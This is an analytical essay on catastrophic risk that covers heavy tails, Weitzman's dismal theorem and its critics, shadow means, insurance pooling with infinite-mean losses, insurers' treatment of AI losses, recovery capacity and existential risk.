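Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's theorem requires not only a heavy tail but also marginal utility that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's utility function therefore has the odd implication that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, which makes every expected value finite.

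Nordhaus also argues that the tail may not be heavy enough for the theorem to hold, even if marginal utility has no limit. In a simplified model, the density of consumption shrinks like c^k as consumption c approaches zero, and expected marginal utility is finite if η is less than k + 1. To estimate k, Nordhaus used ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the observations. The estimate of k was 4.2 for all of these falls and 2.4 for the worst ones. Taking k as roughly 3, Nordhaus concludes that the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

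We can learn little about a global catastrophe from this evidence. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and even Liberia could trade with other countries and receive aid from them. If the whole world suffered such a fall, there would be no outside help.

Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, caps marginal utility and finds that a thin-tailed risk can then be worse than a heavy-tailed one. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose one risk has a 2 percent chance of cutting consumption to a tenth of today's level, and another has a 1 percent chance of cutting it to a thousandth. At η = 2, marginal utility is 100 in the first disaster and 1,000,000 in the second, so the first risk adds 2 to expected marginal utility and the second adds 10,000. If marginal utility is capped at 100, the second adds only 1 while the first still adds 2, so the first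 risk is worse.

Other critics argue for a limit on warming instead. Nordhaus uses ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet by more than about 12°C. But Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that limiting warming does not necessarily limit losses. The usual economic models leave people with some consumption at any finite temperature, even one hot enough to boil blood. If consumption could reach zero at a temperature below the limit, the theorem would apply again. Millner accepts the replies that limit utility itself.

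A reserve that is certain to survive any disaster also caps the loss. If people could put a tenth of today's consumption into such a reserve, future consumption could never fall below 0.1, and at η = 2 marginal utility could never exceed 100. Millner shows that when such a transfer is possible, the best amount to set aside is always less than everything, so an infinite result doesn't always mean that people should sacrifice everything. Millner doubts that anything so secure is available against climate change.

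### How much depends on the bound

Weitzman anticipated these replies and agreed that a bound makes the result finite. The formal version of his theorem includes one, a level D (for "death") below which consumption cannot fall. D depends on λ, which measures how much consumption a society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction. At η = 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a λ of around 100, which puts D at about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for a whole civilization, but nobody knows its value. Under the theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does, no matter how many observations people have.

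Weitzman objects that the answer then depends on λ, a number that people hardly understand. If there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid it when λ is 1,000, but 33 percent when λ is 100. Weitzman thinks the only legitimate way to avoid this problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

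Later studies show that the bound matters a great deal in some models and very little in others. Conte and Kelly (2021) review several in *Understanding the Improbable*. In one, people should pay 10 percent of their consumption each year to prevent all warming if consumption cannot fall below 0.5 percent of today's level, but 99 percent if it can fall to a ten-millionth of today's level. In another, they should pay 3 to 5 percent whether the limit on warming is 20°C or 50°C, but that model assumes that 11°C of warming would destroy only a fifth of output. Millner tried a smooth utility function with an adjustable limit. Expected marginal utility changed by a factor of about 100 million as the limit varied over one range, and hardly changed beyond it.

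A decision can also stay the same when the estimate behind it changes. Conte and Kelly cite a model in which eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4 percent of world output. If people should pay at least that much, eliminating emissions is the right choice whether the most they should pay is 10 percent or 99 percent.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic assumption about utility. But Weitzman's complaint still applies whenever the answer depends on the bound, as the mean does in the Pareto example at α = 0.5. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, and this dependence on the bound is one idea that still holds despite the criticism.

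### The shadow mean

When people do know the cap, they can use it to improve an estimate of the mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a method for losses that look like a power law with α below 1 but cannot exceed some known H. Standard methods for power laws assume that losses have no upper limit, so Taleb and Cirillo first stretch the scale to remove it. They replace each loss Y with a new value Z:

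Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest loss. The formula barely changes losses far below the cap H, but it greatly increases losses near the cap and maps H to infinity. With a cap of 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020, the Black Death's toll rises from 137.5 million to about 138.7 million. The toll of an epidemic that killed half the world would rise from 3.85 billion to about 5.3 billion.

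Taleb and Cirillo call the distribution of the stretched values the dual distribution. They fit an ordinary power-law tail to it, reverse the stretching, and calculate the mean of the original losses. They call this the shadow mean because it is not immediately visible in the data.

Cirillo and Taleb used this method in their pandemic study. The recorded epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths killed 13.9 million people on average, but their shadow mean is 20.1 million. When smaller epidemics are included, the method raises the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence over two thousand years and found a true mean at least 1.5 times the recorded one. In both studies the mean rises because the fitted curve includes disasters larger than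 any on record.

The size of the correction depends on how the tail behaves near the cap. In the Pareto example, every accident that would have exceeded the $10 billion cap costs exactly $10 billion, and the mean is $199 million. With the same cap and α, the mean would be $100 million if such accidents could not happen at all and the remaining probabilities were scaled up proportionally to sum to one.

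Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, raises this objection to the pandemic estimate. Nothing justifies that particular stretching formula, and countless others would agree with it far below the cap. Corral kept the published α of about 0.617, tried several cut-offs, and simulated the mean for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths:

| Cut-off | Mean deaths |
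|---|---|
| The formula of Taleb and Cirillo | 25.7 million |
| Power law that stops abruptly at the world population | 17.9 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of half the world population | 12.5 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of a tenth of the world population | 6.5 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of a hundredth of the world population | 2.6 million |

The first figure differs from 20.1 million because Corral used a simpler power law. The last row is hard to reconcile with a record in which epidemics of this size average 13.9 million deaths. Even without that row, the largest mean is about four times the smallest.

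Corral also found in a simulation that Taleb and Cirillo's smooth cut-off gave a higher mean than an abrupt one, though they had expected a lower one. The mean is higher because their formula concentrates probability just below the world population. This makes an epidemic that kills almost everyone likelier than one that kills somewhat fewer, which Corral calls unphysical.

Physicists usually expect the size of a system to limit the events inside it gradually. To apply that idea here, they would need to find out how the cut-off grows with population, perhaps by comparing isolated regions of different sizes. Corral says the data are too scarce, concludes that calculating the mean is pointless, and recommends other measures of risk.

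One candidate is the chance that a loss exceeds a chosen amount. In the Pareto example, 3.2 percent of accidents cost more than $1 billion, whether the cap is $10 billion or $100 trillion. The figure is the same for any cap above $1 billion, so we can calculate it without knowing exactly where the cap is.

### Where a cap can come from

Cirillo and Taleb agree with Corral that the data cannot show what happens near a distant cap. They write that no one could use a model to distinguish a distant cap from no cap at all, so researchers must analyze the phenomenon before fitting any curve. Someone who wants to rely on a cap has to know how the harm happens and what would stop it from growing.

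A cap on losses is easier to identify for some harms than for others. Taleb and Cirillo note that the available energy limits the damage from an earthquake, and that a reinsurance contract (insurance for insurers) almost always states a maximum claim. But a reinsurer may sell many contracts against the same source of risk, and one disaster could then trigger all of them, so the cap on its total loss is much higher than the cap on any single contract.

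Weitzman contrasts climate change with genetically modified crops in this respect. Natural selection has tried countless genetic combinations in the wild, which gives some reason to think modified crops would not overwhelm wild plants. There is no comparable reason to expect a limit on the damage from climate change, because greenhouse gases have perhaps never entered the atmosphere so fast. Weitzman also mentions runaway computer systems as a catastrophe the theorem might apply to, but doesn't suggest what their cap might be.

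A safeguard can create a cap, but only on the losses it covers. If a company limits an AI agent's spending to $10,000, the agent could still leak customer records or delete a database. If 50,000 companies use the same agent with the same limit and it fails everywhere at once, the spending alone could reach $500 million. To rely on a cap, people need to have considered every way the harm could occur and every place it could occur at the same time.

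### The cap and recovery capacity

A finite mean for war deaths does not make humanity safe. In their study of wars, Cirillo and Taleb remark that an infinite mean would make the annihilation of humanity only a matter of time, but they rule it out because no war can kill more people than exist. Yet if each large war had even a small, fixed chance of killing everyone, an endless series of such wars would eventually do so, even though the mean would be finite throughout.

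A cap on losses prevents ruin by a single accident only if it is no higher than the loss a society can recover from. Suppose that, in the Pareto example, a society can recover from a loss of up to $100 billion. At α = 0.5, about 1 accident in 316 would cost more than that, so the chance of at least one such accident is 27 percent over 100 accidents and 96 percent over 1,000. Lowering the cap from $100 trillion to $1 trillion would cut the expected loss by 90 percent but leave these probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to $10 billion would reduce them to zero.

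Even a cap below the largest loss a society can recover from works only if the society has time to recover between accidents. If it can recover from losses of up to $100 billion, eleven losses of $10 billion in quick succession would exceed that limit, although each is well within it.

Several of the caps in this debate are too high to offer this protection. Taleb and Cirillo note that a firm's capital limits its losses, but a firm that loses all its capital has failed. Weitzman's lower limit on consumption makes the expected value finite, but it represents the death of a society, which would leave nobody to learn from the disaster. A lender, by contrast, can limit each loan to an amount it can afford to lose.

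When harm builds up slowly, people may be able to act before it exceeds their capacity to recover, even if the cap is very high. Conte and Kelly describe a climate model in which a planner learns from rising temperatures how sensitive the climate is. Within a few decades the planner has learned enough to correct course, and the best policy ends up close to what it would have been with full knowledge. Weitzman is less hopeful, because the climate can take centuries to respond fully to past emissions. A sudden disaster would leave no time to correct course.

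A finite cap on losses protects trial and error only if humanity could recover from a loss as large as the cap. In the pandemic study, the cap is the entire world population. This cap makes the mean finite, and the shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths would be a terrible but recoverable loss. But a pandemic that kills everyone would still fall within the cap.

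## The view that very large losses defeat trial and error

Correcting a technology after an accident costs money. Victims need compensation, damaged systems need replacing, and the organization responsible has to survive long enough to change its practices. Insurance, legal liability and public budgets normally cover these costs, but each has a limit. After a single loss above all of these limits, a society could learn clearly what it needs to change but lack the means to change it. This argument applies to catastrophic harm from any distribution, though heavy tails still matter because they affect how well people can share losses.

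### Who pays after an accident

A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer has $5 billion in assets and one of its systems causes $100 billion in damage. A court could order the company to pay for all of it, but the victims would receive at most 5 percent. This limit also weakens the company's reasons to prevent the accident. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $5 million of it. The company would therefore lose money by buying a safeguard that removed the risk for $20 million a year, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected damage.

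Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale. An insurer with $10 billion in reserves can pay ten claims of $1 billion in a year, but a single claim of $20 billion would bankrupt it, and customers with unrelated claims would lose their cover too.

Governments can tax and borrow, so they can absorb much more. Trout and colleagues call government society's insurer of last resort. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 was below $50 billion, though it cost the United States tens of billions. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were well above it, at about $150 billion in today's money. COVID-19 cost the United States about $20 trillion, or two-thirds of its current annual output, and a loss of that size strains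 even a rich government.

### When sharing a loss makes it worse

Insurance pools many people's separate risks, so that each person bears the average loss instead of their own. If the losses are independent and thin-tailed, the average varies much less than any one member's loss. If the tail is heavy enough, the average varies more than one member's loss.

Suppose several firms each have one accident a year, and the losses follow an uncapped Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and α = 0.5. A firm on its own has a 4.5 percent chance of losing more than $500 million. If two firms split their losses equally, each firm's chance of paying more than $500 million rises to 6.3 percent.

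This is because a large average usually comes from one member's enormous loss. For two members to pay more than $500 million each, one of them typically has to lose more than $1 billion. At α = 0.5, a loss above $1 billion is only about 1.4 times rarer than one above $500 million, and either firm could suffer it. Each firm is therefore about 1.4 times (2 ÷ 1.4) as likely to face a bill above $500 million as it would be alone.

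The same reasoning works for n members and any large amount x. The average exceeds x if one member loses more than nx, and any of the n members could be the one:

P(average > x) ≈ n × P(X > nx) = n^(1−α) × P(X > x)

Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of a very large average loss by about n^(1−α). With n = 10, the multiplier is about 3.2 at α = 0.5 and 0.1 at α = 2. Pooling makes very large average losses more likely when α is below 1 and less likely when α is above 1, which is also when the mean of an uncapped loss is finite.

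The formula is an approximation for large x, but Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, prove an exact result. For independent Pareto losses with the same α of at most 1, each extra member of the pool raises the chance that the average loss exceeds any given amount above the minimum loss. Pooling is still harmful when each member has only a small chance of a loss, provided that chance is the same for everyone. This makes the result more relevant to disasters, since most firms have none in most years.

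An infinite mean does not always produce this effect. In the St. Petersburg lottery, a player wins 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so the expected prize is infinite. Chen and colleagues calculate that one ticket has a 25 percent chance of paying at least 8, while the average of three tickets has only about a 24 percent chance. If the prizes were losses, three people who split their combined losses equally would each be slightly less likely to lose at least 8.

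Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, extend these results to losses that build up over time. They show that dividing a fixed exposure among several independent streams of losses can raise an insurer's probability of ruin within a given period. They also find that two kinds of loss can have practically the same far tail but respond differently to pooling. They list earthquakes, nuclear accidents and cyber attacks among the losses that researchers have modelled with an infinite mean.

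All of this assumes that the members' accidents are mostly independent. If every member uses the same AI model and it causes them all the same loss at once, each member's share equals its own loss, so pooling achieves nothing, even if the tail is thin.

### Pools with a cap

Real losses have a cap, so pooling them is useful again if the pool is large enough. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, show that a higher cap requires more members. If the pool has few members relative to the cap, pooling can still raise the chance of a large loss, much as it does without a cap.

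Suppose the loss from each accident is capped at $10 billion, as in the earlier Pareto example. An accident at the cap then costs each of n members $10 billion divided by n, which is more than $500 million only if there are fewer than 20 members. In a bigger pool, several members have to suffer large losses in the same year to push the average loss per member well above $500 million.

| Members in the pool | Chance that each pays over $500 million, no cap | Same chance with a $10 billion cap |
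|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 14% |
| 19 | 19% | 19% |
| 50 | 31% | 5% |
| 100 | 42% | 1.4% |

The cap does not change the first four rows. In a pool of 50 members, each firm is about as likely to face a bill above $500 million as it would be alone, and in a pool of 100 it is much less likely to. If the pool stopped growing at 19 members, each firm would be four times as likely to face such a bill as it would be alone.

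Ibragimov and Walden calculate how high a cap must be to guarantee that pooling hurts. They consider risks with α = 0.85 that can bring gains as well as losses, and express the cap as a multiple of the loss that someone holding one risk alone has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. The cap must be at least 2,672 times that loss for two risks, 5,028 times for five, and 24,728 times for 35. If that loss is $100 million, the caps are about $267 billion, $503 billion and $2.5 trillion.

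These figures may understate how common the problem is. They come from rough bounds, and Ibragimov and Walden say the true thresholds may be considerably lower. In the Pareto example, the cap only needs to exceed the number of members times the loss in question. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for portfolios with unequal shares. If the smallest share is 5 percent, spreading the portfolio more evenly still raises the chance of exceeding any amount from the minimum loss up to 5 percent of the cap.

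An economist might object that people who dislike risk should always prefer to share independent, capped losses. This standard result holds because pooling makes the largest payments rarer. In the example, a lone firm has a 1 percent chance of losing the full $10 billion. In a pool of two, each firm has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying that much, because both must have a $10 billion accident in the same year.

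But Ibragimov and Walden point out that the standard result assumes people keep caring about each further dollar of loss, however much they have already lost. Limited liability breaks that assumption. A firm with $500 million in reserves goes bankrupt whether its bill is $600 million or $10 billion. Its survival depends on the chance of a bill above $500 million, and a small pool increases that chance. The same is true of a society if all losses greater than it can recover from are equally final.

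This matters for Trout and colleagues' proposal that the leading AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover one another against catastrophes. There are few such developers. Suppose there are five, each faces independent Pareto losses with α below 1, and one accident could cost up to $100 billion. A $100 billion accident would cost each member $20 billion, so any member with smaller reserves than that would be more likely to go bankrupt inside the mutual than outside it. If α is well above 1, the mutual would protect them. It might be worth having in either case, because members who pay for one another's accidents have a reason to inspect one another's safety practices. The proposal also includes a government backstop for losses too large for the industry to cover.

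### How insurers treat AI losses now

Insurers are most willing to cover a risk when its losses are frequent, modest and unrelated to one another. AI seems to be getting safer per use but more dangerous overall. One of the organisations behind the report by Trout and colleagues built indexes of AI incidents and AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and use by about 350 percent. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent in two years, although total incidents roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

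At the same time, the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search feature. Wrongful-death suits could each settle for a similar amount. If individual losses grow faster than the incident rate falls, each unit of use becomes more expensive to insure, which an insurer that looked only at the incident rate might miss.

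In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that over 90 percent of this risk is in policies that never mention AI, so insurers have mostly neither priced it nor counted it. Many are now excluding it. In January 2026, the body that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover, and most customers had not checked whether their policies still protected them.

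In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described insurers as split over AI coverage, with no clear standard and a risk of disputes where policies do not mention AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that AI agents are making it harder to decide what counts as a hack. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

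Some insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues say the largest businesses will need ten to a hundred times as much. They think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. For now, they recommend excluding losses caused by failures at the companies that supply AI models, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers. This exclusion leaves customers without cover for the failures most likely to hit them all at once.

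When insurers exclude a risk, they also lose most of their reason to study it. For the risks they cover, they investigate accidents, compare claims across many customers and charge more for dangerous practices. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and building codes later adopted some of its standards. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports that existing products will probably absorb a few large AI losses before insurers treat AI as a class of its own. Insurers would then be learning by trial and error, provided they survive those losses.

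Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that businesses that can't get insurance may hold back from using AI. Slower adoption would have downsides, but it would also mean fewer accidents while nobody is ready to pay for large ones.

### Societies that recovered from very large disasters

The main objection to the view that very large losses defeat trial and error is that societies have survived losses far larger than any private insurer would cover, and have changed their rules afterwards.

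On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke through sea dykes and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Engineers closed the last breach that November. In 1958 the Dutch parliament passed the Delta Act, which required stronger dykes and dams across several estuaries. The programme's last large storm barrier opened in 1997. The country recovered from the flood within years, but took more than four decades to finish correcting its flood defences.

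The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people and cost $150 billion. Trout and colleagues attribute about $14 billion of that to the lives lost and $42 billion to property. Most of the rest was economic activity that stopped because people were afraid, and the collapse of terrorism insurance made that loss worse. Congress took about fourteen months to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of large losses with insurers. The law brought insurers back, but there is evidence that the subsidy also weakened their incentive to control the risk.

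COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost the United States more than a hundred times as much as the attacks did. American output had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the middle of 2021. In 2024 the member states of the World Health Organization amended the rules for how countries report and respond to outbreaks, and in 2025 they adopted a new agreement on pandemics. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments. So societies can recover from an enormous loss without agreeing on what to change, and we will not know how much these changes help until there is another pandemic.

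Nuclear power is a useful comparison because researchers have modelled its accident losses with an infinite mean. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer charged lower premiums for good results. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then declined sharply and that nuclear insurers began keeping more of the risk themselves. Under American law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything above that. This arrangement has let the industry learn from small failures without requiring any one company to be able to pay for the largest possible accident.

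These cases show that a society can still learn after very large losses. Recovery succeeded in all of them, so we cannot use them to estimate how often it fails. The Netherlands and the United States also had large undamaged regions and could trade with the rest of the world. Even the pandemic left power stations, factories and governments intact. A disaster that killed as many people and also destroyed those things would be harder to recover from.

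### When losses arrive faster than repair

A society can also fail through a series of losses, each of which it could have survived alone. Suppose a country can bear up to $100 billion in unrepaired damage and can repair $20 billion a year. A $60 billion disaster leaves it able to bear only $40 billion more. It needs a year of repairs before it can survive another disaster of the same size, and three years to recover fully.

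If such disasters strike at random once every ten years on average, the chance that a second one follows within a year is about 10 percent. At once every two years, the chance is 39 percent. If they come more often than once every three years on average, damage accumulates faster than the country can repair it, and the total will eventually exceed $100 billion.

A rapidly spreading technology could quickly move a country from the safe case to the dangerous one. If $60 billion disasters struck once every twelve years and their frequency then doubled each year, as the AI incident index does, within two years they would be striking once every three years. But there is no evidence that large disasters follow this index, which combines many different kinds of incident.

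How quickly people can correct the cause of a disaster matters as much as how quickly they can repair the damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, ten years for cars and fifty years for nuclear plants. Developers may therefore be able to fix a faulty agent long before a second disaster. Insurers and lawmakers are slower. Claims data can take a year or more to affect how insurers price and select risks, and the laws that followed the Dutch flood and the September 11 attacks took between one and five years. A fault is therefore more likely to be corrected before it causes another disaster if a developer can fix it than if it requires a new law.

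Early losses can also make later corrections harder to afford. If a first disaster bankrupts the main insurers, businesses will have no cover for a second, even a smaller one. Governments can prevent this by promising in advance to cover losses above a set amount, and can require safety measures in return.

Larger losses make trial and error more harmful, but size alone does not stop it from working. If the country in the example suffered a $60 billion disaster every thirty years, the harm would be terrible, but the country would usually have time to rebuild and change its rules before the next one. It would lose the ability to recover and adapt only if a single loss exceeded its recovery capacity, or if losses kept arriving before it had repaired the damage from earlier ones.

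## The view that only unrecoverable harm defeats trial and error

After the Dutch flood, the September 11 attacks and COVID-19, people could still study what had gone wrong and act on it. In 2002 Bostrom argued that humanity's attitudes to danger come from disasters that have happened many times, such as epidemics, earthquakes, industrial accidents and wars. People saw what happened, limited the damage and prepared better for the next one. He argued that this reactive approach cannot work for existential risks, which would destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, because nobody could put the lesson to use.

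The argument does not depend on how likely the disaster is or on the shape of any distribution, and learning theorists have proved formal versions of it. The argument rules out learning from the disaster itself, but people may still learn about the danger beforehand. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of an impact that would end the species, though most serious existential risks have no milder version.

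Bostrom's alternative is a proactive approach, in which people anticipate new dangers and pay to prevent them before any harm occurs. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he admits that getting precautions right the first time is very difficult. Few institutions are capable of it, and a government could use a speculative threat to justify aggression or curbs on civil liberties. The result might even be higher existential risk.

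### Tails, spread and irreversibility

Taleb and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of ruin. They argue that if an action might cause global ruin, nobody should take it until its safety is nearly certain, whatever its benefits. They list fat tails, irreversibility and systemic spread in the same column of their table of risks, but each has a different role in the argument.

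Irreversible harm removes the chance to try again, and how far it spreads through a system determines how many people lose that chance. If a pedestrian crosses the road at the wrong moment and dies, other pedestrians can become more careful. Taleb and colleagues say that progress has always come from bounded mistakes like this one, and that "local failure serves as information for improvement". If a failure reaches everyone, there is nobody outside it to use that information.

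Heavy tails affect how likely ruin is. Taleb and colleagues point out that greater uncertainty about a thin-tailed risk might raise the chance of ruin from 10^(−40) to 10^(−30), which makes no practical difference. With a heavy tail, the chance is much higher to begin with, so the same uncertainty matters more.

A thin tail gives this protection only if recovery capacity is far above the usual loss. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution and a society can recover from anything up to ten standard deviations above the average. The chance of a larger loss is less than 1 in 10^23. If the standard deviation is actually four times what people thought, the limit is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 160.

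A risk can threaten ruin without having a heavy tail. Taleb and colleagues compare risky technologies to Russian roulette, in which the loss has only one possible size. Yet they also sort risks into four quadrants and call the thin-tailed, systemic one safe if people calculate the risks. By their own definitions, the feared ignition of the atmosphere would belong in that quadrant.

The tail can still affect how much warning people get. Suppose a society can recover from losses of up to $100 billion, and three technologies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per trial of causing a larger one:

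| Loss per trial | Median loss | Chance of ruin per trial | Share of losses above $50 billion that are ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either nothing or $200 billion | Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| Exponential (thin-tailed), average $10.9 billion | $7.5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Pareto, minimum $1 million, α = 0.8 | $2.4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 57% |

All three technologies are equally likely to ruin the society. With the exponential distribution, the society would survive the first loss above $50 billion 99 times out of 100, so it would almost certainly have a serious warning before ruin. With the Pareto distribution, the first loss of that size would more likely than not ruin it. The fixed-size risk gives no warning, although its tail is the thinnest.

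### Repeated exposure

A small chance of ruin adds up when people take it again and again. If the chance is p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of ruin within n trials is:

P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each trial carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is 1 percent over 100 trials, 9.5 percent over 1,000, 63 percent over 10,000 and 99.3 percent over 50,000. Someone who considers only the next trial sees the same 1 in 10,000 risk and may find it reasonable every time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

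That conclusion is too strong, because eventual ruin is certain only under some conditions. One sufficient condition is that the trials never stop and the chance of ruin in each never drops below some fixed level. If the chance changes from trial to trial, the probability of surviving all of them is:

P(survival) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If no single trial is certain to cause ruin, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. For example, if the risk is 1 percent in the first trial and halves with each later one, the sum is 2 percent and the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent.

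However, the risk has to fall fast enough. If it is 1 percent in the first trial, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of survival is still about 87 percent after a million trials, and it takes roughly 10^30 to reduce it to half. A society that will run only a few thousand trials has little reason to care about the difference between this case and the one in which the risk halves each time.

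Risk also does not accumulate across trials when they all depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the physicists of 1945 had put the chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere at 1 percent. If the laws of physics had allowed ignition, the first explosion would have caused it. A thousand similar explosions would then have carried a total risk of 1 percent, because surviving the first would have shown that the rest were safe. Treating the explosions as independent trials would have given a total risk of more than 99.99 percent.

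Most technologies probably fall between these extremes. Part of their danger comes from fixed facts, such as whether a design has a fatal flaw, and part from chance events, such as an operator's mistake.

### What could make the risk fall

People cannot learn from their own ruin, so any lesson that lowers the risk must come from elsewhere. They can study smaller failures, run contained experiments or develop better theories. They can also stop taking the risk, or limit who would suffer from a failure. Taleb and colleagues recommend boundaries that stop shocks from spreading, so that an error that could have ruined everyone ruins only one region and the others can learn from it.

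Bostrom gives several reasons to expect less risk once a civilization has mastered most physically possible technology. Self-sustaining space colonies would survive any disaster confined to one planet. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and people would be better at foreseeing dangers and coordinating against them. The philosopher Derek Parfit likewise thought that humanity could survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acts wisely over the next few centuries (quoted in MacAskill, 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*).

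The risk could rise before it falls. Bostrom compares new technologies to balls drawn from an urn, and warns that we might draw a black one, a technology that is easy to use, extremely destructive and impossible to defend against. Nuclear weapons could have been like this if they had not required rare, expensive material. Whether the total risk stays finite depends on whether safety improves faster than new dangers appear, and there is no good estimate of either rate.

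### The cost of ruin

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite. They measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit could justify the risk.

If this were right, people could not compare one risk of ruin with another. A policy with a 1 in 10 chance of ruin and a policy with a 1 in a billion chance would have the same infinite expected harm. Doing nothing would also have infinite expected harm, because humanity can't eliminate existential risk completely. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment.

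Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that life on Earth has survived for 3 billion years. This is sensible, but it lets a small enough probability outweigh the size of the loss, which would be impossible if the loss were infinite.

The argument is still strong if the loss is finite. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, which gives at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10^12 lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive, and very few benefits could justify such a risk.

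But if the harm from ruin is finite, people can weigh one risk against another. A technology with a 1 in a million chance of causing ruin would be worth having if it removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin from some other source. Taleb and colleagues distrust such trades because the new technology may do harm that nobody foresaw. That is a good reason to be cautious about the estimates, and people can be cautious without treating the harm as infinite.

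The size of the finite loss depends on how dangerous the rest of the future is. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overstate the value of reducing existential risk when they ignore this background danger. For example, a civilization that faces a 10 percent chance of ruin every century lasts ten centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, ruin now would prevent about 10^10 future lives, a million times fewer than in Bostrom's estimate.

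Two parts of the ruin argument are in tension. If repeated risks make ruin almost certain before long, any single disaster destroys only a short future. The loss is astronomically large only if the risk later falls to a very low level. Even so, 10^10 lives is more than the number of people alive today, and ruin ends trial and error whatever value anyone puts on the future.

### What a record of survival proves

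A record of n safe trials of a technology rules out only risks of ruin above roughly 3/n per trial, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the chance of ruin is p per trial, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.

A hundred safe trials are therefore compatible with a 3 percent chance of ruin in the next one. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe trials. The rule also assumes that the chance is the same in every trial, so when a developer changes a technology, the earlier trials may be weak evidence of how safe the new version is.

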